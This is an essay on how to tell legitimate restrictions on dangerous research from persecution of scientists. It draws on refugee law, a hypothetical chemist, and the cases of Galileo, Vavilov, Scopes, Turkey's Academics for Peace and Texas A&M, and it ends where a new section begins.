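# Restricting dangerous research and persecuting scientists: where the line falls

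## What it means to restrict research and to persecute a researcher

A restriction on research is a rule or decision that stops scientific work or sets conditions on it. The best-known ones come from governments, but universities, funding agencies, ethics boards and journals also impose them. Restrictions range from a chemistry department's fume hood requirement to the secrecy around nuclear weapons design. Persecution is the severe deprivation of basic rights, such as liberty or a livelihood, because of a person's opinions, beliefs or identity. The usual example of a persecuted scientist is Galileo, whom the Roman Inquisition condemned in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth moves.

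Restricting research and persecuting a researcher are hard to tell apart in practice. A government that punishes a scientist usually cites some danger and some law, and a scientist whom the law stops from doing something really dangerous may feel persecuted and say so. This old problem has returned with experiments that make viruses spread more easily, and again with the proposals of 2025 and 2026 to outlaw research on superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability. Deciding where the line falls first requires a few distinctions, because "banning research" covers acts that have little in common.

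### The stages at which a limit can fall

Research starts with a question and proceeds through experiment, publication and teaching to application, when a company or an army builds something on the finding. An authority can intervene at any of these stages. Limits on application are the most familiar. Governments license drugs and forbid chemical weapons, for example, without telling anyone what to conclude about pharmacology. Questions themselves are hard to police, so officials restrict them through the money, permits and jobs that people need to research them.

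The European Union may soon write protections for several of these stages into law. According to the European Commission's *ERA ACT* overview, the Commission adopted a proposal on 2 December 2026 for a European Research Area Act, with common minimum standards for the freedom of scientific research. *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026) summarises the proposed protections. Researchers could frame their own questions and develop their own methods, and public authorities could not make a question wait for political or ideological approval. Researchers could draw conclusions that the authorities dislike, and choose the form, medium and timing of publication, subject to what they had lawfully agreed with their funders. Authorities could not punish them for lawful public statements about their research. The proposal is still far from becoming binding.

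Scientists seem more willing to accept limits on how they find things out than on what they find. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011), Kempner, Merz and Bosk interviewed 41 academics in 2002 and 2003, including microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists and researchers on drugs and alcohol. Of the 41, 36 agreed that a journal editor should reject a paper if the data came from unethical methods, but 37 disagreed that an editor should reject one if the results would undermine or clash with society's norms. The gap is very wide, though the sample is small and leans towards successful people at highly ranked American universities, so it may not represent scientists in general.

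### From a refused grant to a prison cell

Instruments differ in severity as well as in timing. The mildest is refusing funding, which leaves a scientist free to look for it elsewhere. Licensing allows the work only after approval and under set conditions, as when an ethics board reviews a study on human subjects. Secrecy lets the work continue but keeps the results from other scientists, sometimes through prior restraint, an order that stops a publication before it appears. A ban ends the work for everyone in the jurisdiction. Dismissal and prison are the most severe and, unlike the milder instruments, target the scientist rather than the project.

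This ordering reflects what happens to the researcher but is a poor guide to what happens to the knowledge. A scientist interviewed by Kempner and colleagues described a colleague who studied controlled drinking, which means trying to teach alcoholics to drink moderately instead of abstaining. A state council on drug and alcohol abuse discovered that it was paying for the study and withdrew the money, and the colleague left the field. The same scientist recalled a congressman whose bill held up the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, until the agency agreed not to fund a study of marijuana and sexual behaviour. These stories are second-hand and come from someone who takes a side in the dispute. But if they are even roughly right, denying funding can stop research on a topic about as effectively as a law can.

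The expectation of trouble often constrains research even when nobody refuses anything, and the interviewees mentioned it more than any other constraint. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people abandon lawful work because they fear punishment or a public row.

A severe punishment also doesn't by itself show that a scientist was persecuted. Any enforceable ban is backed by penalties such as fines, dismissal or prison, including bans that nearly everyone supports. To judge whether an imprisoned scientist was persecuted, we also need to know what the state was trying to stop.

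### How, what, and which answer

Restrictions also differ in whether they depend on the subject of the research. An incidental restriction governs how, where or with what safeguards people do research, whatever the subject. Examples are rules on radioactive waste, patient consent and the care of laboratory animals. A substantive restriction forbids or limits research because of what it studies or would reveal. As a rough test, a rule is incidental if it would still apply when the researcher changed topic but kept the same materials and procedures.

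The test can mislead, because officials can use an incidental rule for a substantive purpose. They might write safety conditions that only one disfavoured line of work cannot meet, or delay its permits. Even a rule made in good faith can influence what scientists choose to study. Kempner and colleagues cite a report that growing regulation of biohazardous materials had discouraged some scientists from controversial work.

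Substantive restrictions divide further into hazard-based and viewpoint-based ones. A hazard-based restriction rests on physical harm that the work or its results could enable, such as a poisoning or an epidemic. A viewpoint-based restriction depends on which conclusion the researcher reaches or teaches. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the restriction would still apply if the result were the opposite. A ban on making a pathogen more contagious applies whether the experimenter expects to succeed or fail, while a ban on saying that the harvest failed does not affect a researcher who finds that the harvest was good.

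These categories have to accommodate the older idea that some knowledge is forbidden. People have given three sorts of reason for forbidding knowledge: it can be had only by unacceptable means, such as experiments on unwilling people; it is dangerous; or it offends against an order that people hold sacred, typically by giving humans powers thought to belong to God. According to Kempner and colleagues, scholars recognise only two main types of forbidden knowledge, because they treat the breach of a sacred order as itself the danger. It seems better to keep danger and sacrilege separate, because people of any creed can check whether a compound kills rats, but not whether it is an affront to heaven.

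The three reasons do not correspond exactly to the kinds of restriction. An objection to means usually leads to an incidental rule, which lapses once someone finds an acceptable way to get the same data. Danger leads to hazard-based rules if the danger is physical; an official who says that a finding endangers public morals is using the word in a different sense. Sacredness leads to a viewpoint-based restriction when a statement itself gives offence, as the claim that the Earth moves did. But Germany's 1990 law against research on human embryos is neither viewpoint-based nor hazard-based. It applies whatever a researcher concludes, and its main ground was not that the research could help someone cause physical harm. Laws like it are substantive restrictions on moral grounds, and it would be equally wrong to call them persecution or public safety measures.

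Kempner and colleagues note that knowledge also becomes forbidden when inquiry threatens powerful interests. People who want a ban for this reason hardly ever say so. They have to give one of the respectable reasons instead, and danger is the most convenient.

### Prosecution and persecution in refugee law

Officials who decide asylum claims face this problem regularly. When an applicant says that the police at home want to arrest her, the officials must decide whether she is fleeing persecution or an ordinary criminal charge. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, wrote its *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (1979) for such decisions, and it is still a good source for the relevant considerations.

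There is no universally accepted definition of persecution. UNHCR infers from the 1951 Refugee Convention that threatening someone's life or freedom always amounts to persecution if the reason is their political opinion, religion, race, nationality or the particular social group they belong to. Violating their human rights in other serious ways for one of these reasons also counts. Punishment for an ordinary crime normally does not.

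Scientific opinion is not on the list. A chemist's view of a reaction mechanism would not ordinarily make her a refugee. But the Handbook's account of political opinion covers opinions that criticize the authorities' policies or methods and that the authorities do not tolerate, including opinions they merely attribute to a person. An epidemiologist who counts more deaths than the ministry does could plausibly be covered, even if she has never thought about politics.

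Much then depends on the reason for the punishment. UNHCR distinguishes prosecution for an opinion from prosecution for a punishable act committed for political motives. Someone who commits sabotage for a political cause and faces the usual penalty is not a refugee on that account alone. The distinction is hard to apply because states rarely admit to punishing an opinion and more often allege a crime. The Handbook gives the example of a person charged with an offence against "public order" for handing out pamphlets, where the real reason may be their content.

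Whether the law applies to everyone also matters. Punishment under "a law of general application" is not generally persecution, according to UNHCR's 2004 guidelines on religious claims, which CPTI's *Conscientious Objectors as Refugees* quotes in discussing people who refuse military service. But *Is the act a sufficiently severe violation of human rights*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), says that legal and police measures can amount to persecution if they are discriminatory in themselves or if officials carry them out in a discriminatory way. UNHCR thinks discriminatory application is more common than discriminatory laws.

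A law may still be a means of persecution even if it applies to everyone. A statute that forbids anyone to teach the evolution of species will, in practice, only catch biology teachers. The Handbook gives a similar example, in which someone is prosecuted for giving a child "illegal" religious instruction. That prosecution may in itself amount to persecution, even if the police did not enforce the law selectively.

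Finally, the size of the penalty matters. Excessive or arbitrary punishment can amount to persecution even if the person did commit the offence. UNHCR also counts discrimination as persecution when it has seriously damaging consequences, and one of its examples is a serious restriction on the right to earn a living. A professor whom the state dismisses and then bars from every other post in her field may therefore have a claim even if she was never jailed.

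So knowing that a researcher broke the law does not settle whether she is being persecuted. The law itself may fall below human rights standards, officials may enforce it selectively, the charge may be a pretext, or the sentence may be disproportionate. UNHCR warns that asylum officials often judge such laws by their own country's legislation, and it recommends the international human rights covenants as a better standard. The European proposal may have a similar problem. As Maassen and Palmowski describe it, the act would protect researchers from punishment for "lawful" public statements. A government that first outlawed a statement would presumably argue that the protection no longer applied, and whether that argument succeeded would depend on what other European law allows a government to outlaw.

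### One chemist, five laws

A hypothetical case shows how these distinctions work together. A chemist studies a nerve toxin that forms as a by-product in a state pesticide plant. In every version below, she knowingly does what the prosecutors allege, and she receives a heavy fine and a ban on working in any laboratory.

Suppose the law bans handling substances this toxic outside a sealed hood, and she used an open bench. She would have broken the same rule with any other substance as toxic. The rule is an incidental restriction, and although the penalty looks steep, it doesn't dictate what she studies.

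A law that forbids everyone to make the compound at all, because a jar of it could poison a crowd, is a substantive, hazard-based restriction. If the compound were also the only route to an antidote, the law might be a bad one, but that would not make it persecution.

A restriction could instead let the chemist make the compound but forbid her to publish the recipe. The reason is still the danger that a jar of the compound poses to a crowd, so the restriction is still hazard-based, but it now applies to publication. It also affects other chemists, who can no longer check her work.

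Suppose instead that the law allows publication of the recipe but forbids anyone to say publicly that the compound is leaking into the river and making people ill. The ministry explains that such claims cause panic. A scientist who tests the same water and reports that it is safe commits no offence. This restriction is viewpoint-based, even if the ministry is sincerely worried about panic.

In the last version, the law again bans publishing the recipe, in exactly the same words. The researcher's article about the river contains one sentence on how the compound forms inside the plant, which prosecutors call a recipe. Textbooks have printed the full recipe for twenty years. Her colleague repeated it in the report that cleared the plant, and no one charged him. The statute was written to address a hazard, but prosecutors are using it against her because of her viewpoint. A reader who had only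 the statute and the verdict could not tell this case from the one in which the recipe was a real secret.

Losing her profession is a severe deprivation in all five versions, but it is persecution only when she loses it because of what she said about the river.

### Four questions to put to any case

*What does the authority forbid?* The answer should name an act and a stage of the research, such as making the compound, publishing the recipe, or telling the town, because "dangerous research" doesn't specify either.

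To judge why an authority restricted research, one can look first at its stated reason, then at whether it applies that reason to research whose conclusions it welcomes. In the invented case, the ministry left the colleague's report alone, which is better evidence of its motives than anything it says about them.

It helps to know whether whoever decided to restrict the research stood to gain from silence, and whether anyone independent could overrule them. Many of the researchers whom Kempner and colleagues interviewed wanted scientists to judge which work is too dangerous, and had little respect for legislators on the subject. Yet 23 of the 41 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how they do it, while 15 disagreed. Scientists have careers in the fields they would be judging, and a ministry that runs a pesticide plant has a stake in what people say about pollution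 in the river.

One test is whether recanting would satisfy the authority. If a chemist who reported that a river was polluted can have the charges dropped by signing a statement that it is clean, she was being prosecuted for her opinion. If the law instead forbids making a compound, the police will still confiscate it even if she declares it harmless. Courts also reward remorse for ordinary crimes, but regretting an act is different from denying a finding. An authority worried about a recipe will ask her to take the paper down, not to swear that the recipe fails. Some regimes punish people who have already recanted, to frighten others or because they hated those people for who they were, so an authority may still be persecuting a researcher even if recanting would not help her.

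## Scientists punished for their conclusions and their teaching

Persecution is harder to recognise when authorities don't openly demand that someone recant. The Roman Inquisition told Galileo that it would absolve him if he recanted. But a Soviet court convicted the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov of sabotage and spying, and a Tennessee court fined the schoolteacher John Scopes for teaching evolution, regardless of what he believed.

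### Galileo's offence

In 1616 the Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, first took up Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun. Its theological advisers rejected the theory, and officials then ordered Galileo to give it up. The sentence passed on him in 1633 repeated the advisers' verdict. It described the claim that the Sun stands still at the centre of the world as "absurd, philosophically false, and formally heretical", in the translation in Ohio State University's *Documents in the Case of Galileo*. In his abjuration, which physics.info reproduces, Galileo acknowledged an order not to hold, defend or teach the theory in any way, in speech or writing.

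Astronomers could still use Copernicus's mathematics to predict the positions of the planets, as long as they treated the Earth's motion as a device for calculating. The restriction was therefore almost purely on viewpoint, since the same tables and diagrams were lawful or unlawful depending on whether the author said the theory was true.

In 1632 Galileo published the *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, in which three characters debate whether the Earth moves. Church censors had licensed the book, but he had not told them about the order of 1616. The Inquisition summoned him to Rome and on 22 June 1633 found him "vehemently suspected" of heresy, an offence one grade below heresy. The cardinals also concluded that he had disobeyed the 1616 order, but they convicted him for appearing to believe that the Earth moves. If they had convicted him of disobedience, his defenders would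 have had to argue about whether the order was just.

The court banned the *Dialogue*, sentenced Galileo to prison for as long as the Inquisition pleased, and told him to recite seven psalms of penance every week for three years. According to the text that Fordham University hosts, it offered him absolution if he abjured "with a sincere heart and unfeigned faith". He did so the same day. If he had refused, he would have risked burning, the usual fate of heretics who would not repent. The Pope commuted the prison sentence to house arrest, which lasted until Galileo died in 1642.

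It did not give him back the right to publish either. According to the Museo Galileo, a science history museum in Florence, the Inquisition soon forbade its inquisitors to give opinions in favour of printing his work. His last great book, on the strength of materials and the motion of falling bodies, was printed in Leiden in 1638. Because the ban also covered his work on mechanics, concern about one astronomical theory doesn't explain it.

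The procedure also targeted belief. Kelly argues in *Galileo's Non-Trial (1616), Pre-Trial (1632–1633), and Trial (May 10, 1633)* that the Church designed inquisition to prosecute public crimes, and that judges regularly disregarded suspects' rights once they used it against heresy. The day before they sentenced Galileo, his judges questioned him under threat of torture about what he had privately thought when he wrote the book.

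Historians point out that Galileo's case involved a personal quarrel with Pope Urban VIII as well as a conflict between science and religion. Urban, born Maffeo Barberini, had written a poem in Galileo's honour while he was a cardinal. After he became pope in 1623, he let Galileo write about the Copernican system as a hypothesis. Urban wanted the book to include his favourite argument, that an all-powerful God could produce the tides in ways no human would guess. Galileo gave it to Simplicio, the character who loses nearly every exchange. Urban came to believe that Galileo had deceived him, and perhaps mocked him. He was also under pressure from Spanish cardinals, who accused him of being too lenient with heretics during the Thirty Years' War.

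Galileo's trial was persecution, even though pride and politics may well explain why the Inquisition tried him when it could have had his book corrected. Pope Urban VIII could take revenge through a heresy charge only because the Church had already made an opinion about astronomy punishable.

### Charges of sabotage and terrorism

Vavilov directed the Soviet Union's main institute of plant breeding and built one of the largest seed collections in the world. His opponent was Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist and claimed that crops could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. Lysenko promised to improve harvests quickly, and Stalin favoured him.

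The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, while he was collecting plants in western Ukraine. No Soviet law forbade genetics at the time. Prosecutors used Article 58 of the criminal code, which covered counter-revolutionary crimes, and accused him of belonging to an anti-Soviet organisation, sabotaging agriculture and spying. In July 1941 a military court sentenced him to death after a hearing that lasted a few minutes. The authorities commuted the sentence to twenty years, but he died in prison in Saratov in January 1943, weakened by hunger. The Military Collegium of the Soviet Supreme Court annulled the verdict in 1955.

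Vavilov's scientific dispute with Lysenko was probably not the only reason for the arrest that led to his death. Other Soviet geneticists went on working for years after his arrest, and his foreign contacts alone could have made him a target. He had also helped Lysenko early on by praising his work. But the police document that justified the arrest accused Vavilov of promoting hostile theories and of fighting Lysenko's, and it is very hard to imagine the police building the same case against a botanist who agreed with Lysenko. The police also arrested several of Vavilov's closest colleagues, and Lysenko took over the genetics institute that Vavilov had directed.

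Turkish prosecutors also used a law that was not about opinion, though the penalties were far milder. In January 2016, 1,128 academics initially signed a petition titled "We will not be party to this crime" (Academics for Peace, 2019). It criticised military operations in the mainly Kurdish south-east and called for renewed peace talks with the PKK, an armed Kurdish group. The number of signatories eventually reached 2,212. Prosecutors charged signatories with propaganda for a terrorist organisation under Article 7/2 of the Anti-Terror Law. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2019) reports that over 700 were charged and that the longest sentences were three years, while Academics for Peace's *Hearing Statistics* list 822 signatories on trial.

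These academics were tried for signing a petition, not for their research. Their case is still closer to the refugee-law idea of persecution than Galileo's is, because it directly concerns political opinion. It also shows how a state can use a general law against a viewpoint. An academic who had signed a statement praising the same military operations would not have risked prosecution under the statute on terrorist propaganda.

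All 204 prosecutions that finished before Turkey's Constitutional Court intervened ended in a sentence. According to the Turkey Litigation Project, the courts had deferred the prison terms of all the convicted applicants to the Constitutional Court except the political scientist Füsun Üstel, who went to prison on a fifteen-month sentence. The others faced a probationary period, and if they committed another offence during it, they would serve both sentences. In a country where a petition can count as terrorism, that risk is a strong reason to stop writing about politics.

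On 26 July 2019 the Constitutional Court ruled that the convictions violated freedom of expression. Academics for Peace reported that the judges split eight to eight, and the academics won because the court's president, whose vote decides a tie, sided with them. A lower court acquitted a signatory for the first time that September, and by 7 November courts had acquitted 491, according to the human rights group Front Line Defenders. The constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2020) adds that some courts acquitted with open reluctance.

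### When the state is also the employer

An acquittal did not give the Turkish academics their jobs back. After the failed coup of July 2016, the government had dismissed many signatories by emergency decree, although, as Verfassungsblog points out, they had no connection with the coup. Academics for Peace counted 409 signatories dismissed this way. The decrees also barred them from public service and cancelled their passports. The commission that heard their complaints had no power to consider freedom of expression. According to *Barış Akademisyenlerinin 215 dosyası Danıştay'da bekliyor* (2026), from the Turkish news site bianet, reinstatement had become final in only 23 of their lawsuits more than ten years after the petition, and 215 files were waiting at the Council of State, the highest administrative court. That court has held that a signature alone does not prove a link to terrorism.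 An Ankara appeals court nevertheless refused to reinstate the signatory Hakan Koçak, according to bianet's *Barış Bildirisi'nde yargı çelişkisi* (2026).

The Soviet government completed its suppression of genetics in much the same way. At a session of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in August 1948, the academy's president, Lysenko, denounced genetics as a false bourgeois science in a speech Stalin had personally edited. On the last day Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the speech, and after that nobody could safely debate the matter. Ministries dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and rewrote the syllabus, all without a law against genetics. The government needed none because it ran every university and institute, so dismissed geneticists had nowhere else to practise genetics. The ban lasted until Lysenko's fall in the mid-1960s.

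Employers have to exercise some control over teaching, because someone must decide what a course covers. A lecturer hired to teach algebra who spent the term on astrology would probably be disciplined at any university. Criminal law applies everywhere in a country, but an employer's rules normally apply only during working hours. A professor who may not assign a book can still write about it, lecture on it elsewhere or look for another job. This difference shrinks as the employer's share of the available jobs grows, and it had nearly disappeared in the Soviet Union, where the state controlled nearly all jobs.

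Tennessee's Butler Act of March 1925 forbade teachers in publicly funded schools and universities to deny the biblical account of creation and teach instead that humans descend from lower animals. The act was in effect a rule about the syllabus, but breaking it was a crime punishable by a fine of $100 to $500. That July, a jury in Dayton convicted John Scopes after about nine minutes of deliberation, and the judge fined him $100.

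In 1927 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the act, reasoning that the state was only directing its own employees and that Scopes was still free to teach evolution outside the state's service. But it overturned his conviction because the state constitution required a jury to set any fine above $50, and a jury had not set his. That ended the case before Scopes could appeal to the US Supreme Court, and the act stayed in force until 1967.

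Scopes is an odd martyr. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had advertised for a teacher willing to test the law, and Dayton's businessmen recruited him partly because a famous trial would be good for the town. Scopes was not sure he had ever taught evolution. His lawyer, Clarence Darrow, asked the jury for a guilty verdict so that the defence could appeal. William Jennings Bryan, the politician who helped the prosecution, offered to pay the fine. Bryan objected to the insult to Genesis, but he also thought Darwinism taught people to despise the weak and admire war. This second objection concerned the danger of people believing a theory, not of anything they could build with it.

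Scopes was not persecuted in the sense of losing a basic right. He chose to be prosecuted, the penalty was small, and he went on to study geology. But the Butler Act also forced biology teachers elsewhere in Tennessee who did not want publicity to leave out human evolution or risk a criminal record, while colleagues who taught the Genesis account faced no such risk.

### Plato at Texas A&M

The Tennessee judges' argument about public employees has resurfaced in Texas. In 2025 a student at Texas A&M University, a public university, secretly recorded her confrontation with a professor, Melissa McCoul, over a lesson on gender identity. A Republican state lawmaker posted the video. The university's president at first defended McCoul, then fired her, and resigned within days under criticism from the governor (Priest, 2026, *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender*). Officials cited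 a technical problem with her course description, but Priest, Gutteridge and McGee (2025), in *How a secret recording upended Texas A&M*, found that officials struggled to give the exact reasons for the firing. Faculty members called it political.

The regents, who govern the university system, then changed its rules in November and again in December 2025. The Texas A&M University System's *08.01 Civil Rights Protections and Compliance* (2025) bars courses that "advocate race or gender ideology", or topics related to sexual orientation or gender identity. The head of each university can approve exceptions for certain courses outside the core curriculum, the general courses that undergraduates choose from to meet degree requirements. "Gender ideology" means the idea that self-assessed gender identity should replace biological sex, or that biological sex has less value or legitimacy. "Race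 ideology" includes shaming a race or assigning its members guilt for the acts of their presumed ancestors.

On 6 January 2026, a week before term, Texas A&M gave the philosophy professor Martin Peterson a day to decide how to comply with the policy. He could drop the material on race and gender, along with readings from Plato's *Symposium*, from his introductory course on contemporary moral problems, or he could teach a different course. Daily Nous' *Texas A&M Bans Plato* (2026) identifies the disputed passages as Aristophanes' myth that humans were once double creatures whom the gods split in two, and Diotima's account of love as a ladder. When Peterson submitted his syllabus for review, he had told the university that he advocated no ideology and taught students to evaluate arguments. He replaced the readings with lectures on free speech and academic freedom and a newspaper article about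 his own case. No state law required the policy, as he noted, and the regents could have dropped it the next day.

The university system says it wants to restore public trust and keep teaching in line with its academic mission. One of its vice chancellors told the regents that the aim was a transparent review, "not policing individual speech" (PBS, *New Texas A&M policy requires professors to get approval*). That defence deserves some weight, because the rule on courses does not stop Peterson from publishing whatever he likes about the *Symposium*, and a separate clause exempts scholarly research from the policy's bans on diversity programmes.

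But the rule depends partly on viewpoint. Under the regents' definition, a lecturer advocates "gender ideology" by arguing that gender identity should always take precedence over biological sex, but not by arguing the reverse. The wording on sexual orientation and gender identity covers those topics whichever side the lecturer takes, which is presumably why a myth in a dialogue some 2,400 years old had to be removed. Peterson suffered a viewpoint-based restriction, but in the setting where an employer has the best claim to impose one, and it was not persecution. McCoul's dismissal is more serious, though she too remained free to look for work elsewhere.

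A federal court in Houston is considering whether the policy is lawful. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and four professors sued the regents on 3 August 2026, and on 17 September they asked for an order suspending the policy until judgment, according to ACLU of Texas' *American Association of University Professors, et al. vs. Albritton, et al* (2026). The ACLU, which represents them, alleges that officials also stopped instructors from teaching the film *Moonlight* and information about civil rights. By late October the AAUP was urging the judge not to dismiss its claims, according to Law360's *Union Fights To Preserve Challenge To Texas A&M 'Woke' Ban*. The law is unsettled because in 2006 the US Supreme Court held that the constitution does not protect what public employees say as part of their duties, but left open whether that applies to scholarship and teaching.

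Punishing academics for what they say outside the classroom is harder to defend as course management. In January 2026 the University of Arkansas withdrew its offer to make Emily Suski dean of its law school (Luckhurst, 2026, *“Direct Repression” of Academics on the Rise, Report Finds*). The university said feedback from elected officials had influenced its decision. The officials objected to a brief Suski had signed supporting transgender students' right to play on sports teams matching their gender identity.

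### How common it is

Luckhurst was reporting on the annual count by Scholars at Risk, an organisation that helps threatened academics. Its *Free to Think 2026* (2026) lists 382 attacks on universities, their staff and their students in 59 countries and territories between July 2025 and June 2026. The year before, the organisation documented 395 attacks in 49 countries and territories.

These figures include police violence against student protesters and the killing of university leaders as well as wrongful imprisonment and lost jobs, so they don't show how many scientists were persecuted. One event can also be counted more than once. CAUT's *Academic freedom under threat around the world*, from the Canadian university teachers' association, gives 328 verified incidents for the same earlier year and notes that an incident may involve several types of conduct, which probably explains why its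 number is lower than 395. Monitors can also count only what they hear about. A scholar who avoids a forbidden subject altogether leaves no incident to record, so a country where scholars are thoroughly frightened could have few recorded incidents.

The Academic Freedom Index, which relies on experts' ratings of each country, partly makes up for this. Scholars at Risk, which helped develop the index, says that over the past decade academic freedom declined significantly in 50 of the 179 countries rated and improved in nine. Brazil shows that a decline can be reversed. Its score, on a scale from zero to one, fell from 0.81 in 2016 to 0.44 in 2019, under a president who cut university funds on ideological grounds, but was back at 0.85 by 2025.

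### What would have satisfied the authorities

Galileo had to recant to be absolved, and recanting also made some difference in the Soviet Union in 1948. On the last day of the session, several geneticists renounced their views. Anton Zhebrak renounced his soon afterwards in a letter to the party newspaper but still lost his university chair. Iosif Rapoport refused to recant, and the party expelled him. He spent years working in geology.

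Turkish judges wanted something similar from the forensic scientist Şebnem Korur Fincancı, who had endorsed the peace petition. According to Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2019* (2019), a court sentenced her to two and a half years in December 2018, and the presiding judge refused to reduce or suspend the term because she had shown no remorse. The only thing she could have shown remorse for was a statement, so doing so would have come very close to retracting it.

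The test fails for Vavilov. After months of interrogation he confessed to sabotage, and the court still sentenced him to death. It fails differently for Scopes and Peterson, whose superiors never asked them to change their minds. Scopes could have complied by skipping a chapter, and Peterson by changing a reading list. A chemist can also comply with a ban on making nerve gas by not making it, so we can't tell a bad rule from a good one by whether obedience would have been enough.

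The treatment of people who gave the opposite answer is a better guide. Astronomers who said that the Earth stood still were safe in Rome, and anti-Copernican books flourished in Italy after Galileo recanted, according to the Museo Galileo. Lysenko's followers took over the geneticists' posts. In both cases, the authority had decided which answer was right before the accused spoke, and punished them for contradicting it.

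None of these authorities could point to a physical harm that someone might do with the forbidden knowledge. Soviet prosecutors came closest when they accused Vavilov of damaging the country's agriculture. But that damage would have come from a mistaken theory, and field trials could have shown whether he was mistaken. After 1948 the state closed the laboratories that might have run those trials, and Lysenko was president of the Academy that had ruled on the question.

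## The case for leaving every question open

Cases like Lysenko's have led many scientists and lawyers to argue that governments should never forbid research into a question. On this view, a state may regulate the means of research quite strictly (incidental restrictions) but may not restrict which questions scientists study (substantive restrictions). Four arguments support this position, but they don't all justify protecting the same kinds of research.

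### Fallible censors

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the best-known argument for leaving every question open. A government that silences an opinion may be silencing the truth, because no government is infallible. Mill anticipated the objection that governments also make mistakes about taxes and wars, yet nobody concludes that they should give up either. He answered that people have good reason to act on a belief only if others have been free to attack it and have failed. A minister who bases taxes on a mistaken theory can learn of the mistake from critics, but not after banning their criticism. Mill also thought that even false opinions were worth hearing, because people understand a true one better when they have to defend it.

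This argument fits Galileo better than it fits a chemist with a recipe for nerve gas. The Inquisition claimed to know that Copernicus was wrong. A government that suppresses the recipe believes that the recipe works, so it isn't claiming to be infallible about chemistry. But Mill also answered contemporaries who wanted to shield certain beliefs from attack because they were useful, whether or not they were true, and that answer does apply to the recipe. He said that the usefulness of a belief is itself a matter of opinion, and needs debate as much as its truth does. Claims about danger need debate for the same reason. An official who calls a finding too dangerous to pursue is predicting who would use it and what defences others could build, and nobody can check that prediction if the reasons are secret.

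Mill thought opinions should be freer than actions. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An experiment is an action, so Mill's principle doesn't protect experiments that put other people at risk.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more concerned with how science makes progress. Márta Fehér traces his hostility to planned science partly to a journey through the Soviet Union in 1935 and to the Lysenko affair, which horrified him. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that each can watch for gaps that the others' pieces open. If they divide the pieces and work separately, few pieces in each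 share will fit together. If they appoint a director, the team can achieve only what one person can think of. Scientists coordinate by reading each other's results and choosing their own next problem, and Polanyi concluded that directing them from the centre would bring science virtually to a standstill.

Some of Polanyi's evidence came from Britain. In 1945 the committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to help balance the development of research. The Society's committees drew up lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee, which recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry. He was a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, and nobody there ever drew his attention to the recommendation.

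That shows how little one weak committee could do, but "standstill" is too strong. The Manhattan Project directed thousands of scientists to build an atomic bomb, and they succeeded in about three years. Polanyi's claim is hard to refute because he set aside the work of government and industrial laboratories and credited Soviet successes to individuals who followed their own ideas.

Forbidding a line of research also differs from planning one, and Polanyi accepted that states can forbid research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, with Soviet genetics as his example. But his puzzle analogy suggests that a ban deprives science of more than the answer to the forbidden question. Researchers in neighbouring fields lose findings the banned research would have supplied, and the official who imposes the ban can't tell which findings those are.

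Polanyi also did not want scientists to treat every question as equally worth pursuing. He thought journals had to reject implausible papers or cranks would swamp them. He observed that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception, and that scientists would severely discourage yet another test of Lysenko's theory that organisms inherit acquired characters. He cared most that scientists did the rejecting, by standards they applied to one another.

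### Results nobody expected

When asked on a BBC discussion programme in January 1945 what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, neither Polanyi nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi argued that Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when he began, because a dozen or more major discoveries still had to be made.

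A government that closes a question can't know what it is giving up. In 1889 two researchers in Germany who were studying digestion removed a dog's pancreas. The dog developed diabetes, which set others on the path to insulin. In the 1960s biologists studied the enzymes bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA, and those enzymes became the basic tools of genetic engineering. By closing a question, a government may even lose the best defence against the danger that worried it, since research that could make a pathogen worse can also lead to a vaccine.

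But if nobody can foresee the benefits of research, nobody can foresee the harms either, and Polanyi's own example ended in a weapon. Defenders of open inquiry therefore also have to argue that the surprises have been good on balance. That seems right so far, but it is a weak defense if one bad surprise could outweigh all the good ones.

The BBC story also supports this argument less than it seems to. By January 1945, many people in secret laboratories knew the answer that Polanyi and Russell could not guess. Physicists had begun to discuss a bomb in 1939, soon after they learned that uranium atoms split. Research tends to become more predictable as it approaches an application, so the argument is a much better reason to leave an early question about light and time open than to allow the last steps towards a weapon.

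### What voters need to know

James Madison wrote in 1822 that popular government without popular information, or the means of acquiring it, would be the prologue to a farce or a tragedy. He was writing about public education, but Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, applies his remark to laboratory research. Voters can't judge a policy if the state has stopped anyone from finding out what the policy does. Ram also draws on the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who thought the point of free speech was to give each side of a policy question a hearing.

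One of Ram's examples is gun violence. Research might show that laws allowing people to carry guns openly save lives, or that they lead to more deaths. Officials who can prevent such a study don't have to censor its results. Ram cites a report that the injury centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, had gone twenty years without funding for research on gun violence.

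The argument is strongest when the research bears on something the government has done or might do. It offers less protection to instructions for causing harm, because citizens can debate whether to guard the milk supply without knowing what dose of toxin would poison it. But technical detail is sometimes part of the debate. *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* (Weinstein 2009) discusses a 2005 article that modelled a terrorist attack on American milk and criticised the industry's weak security. The federal government asked the journal not to publish the article. The journal published it after a delay, having concluded that a simple web search would turn up everything in it that a terrorist could use.

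### Five problems with passing a law

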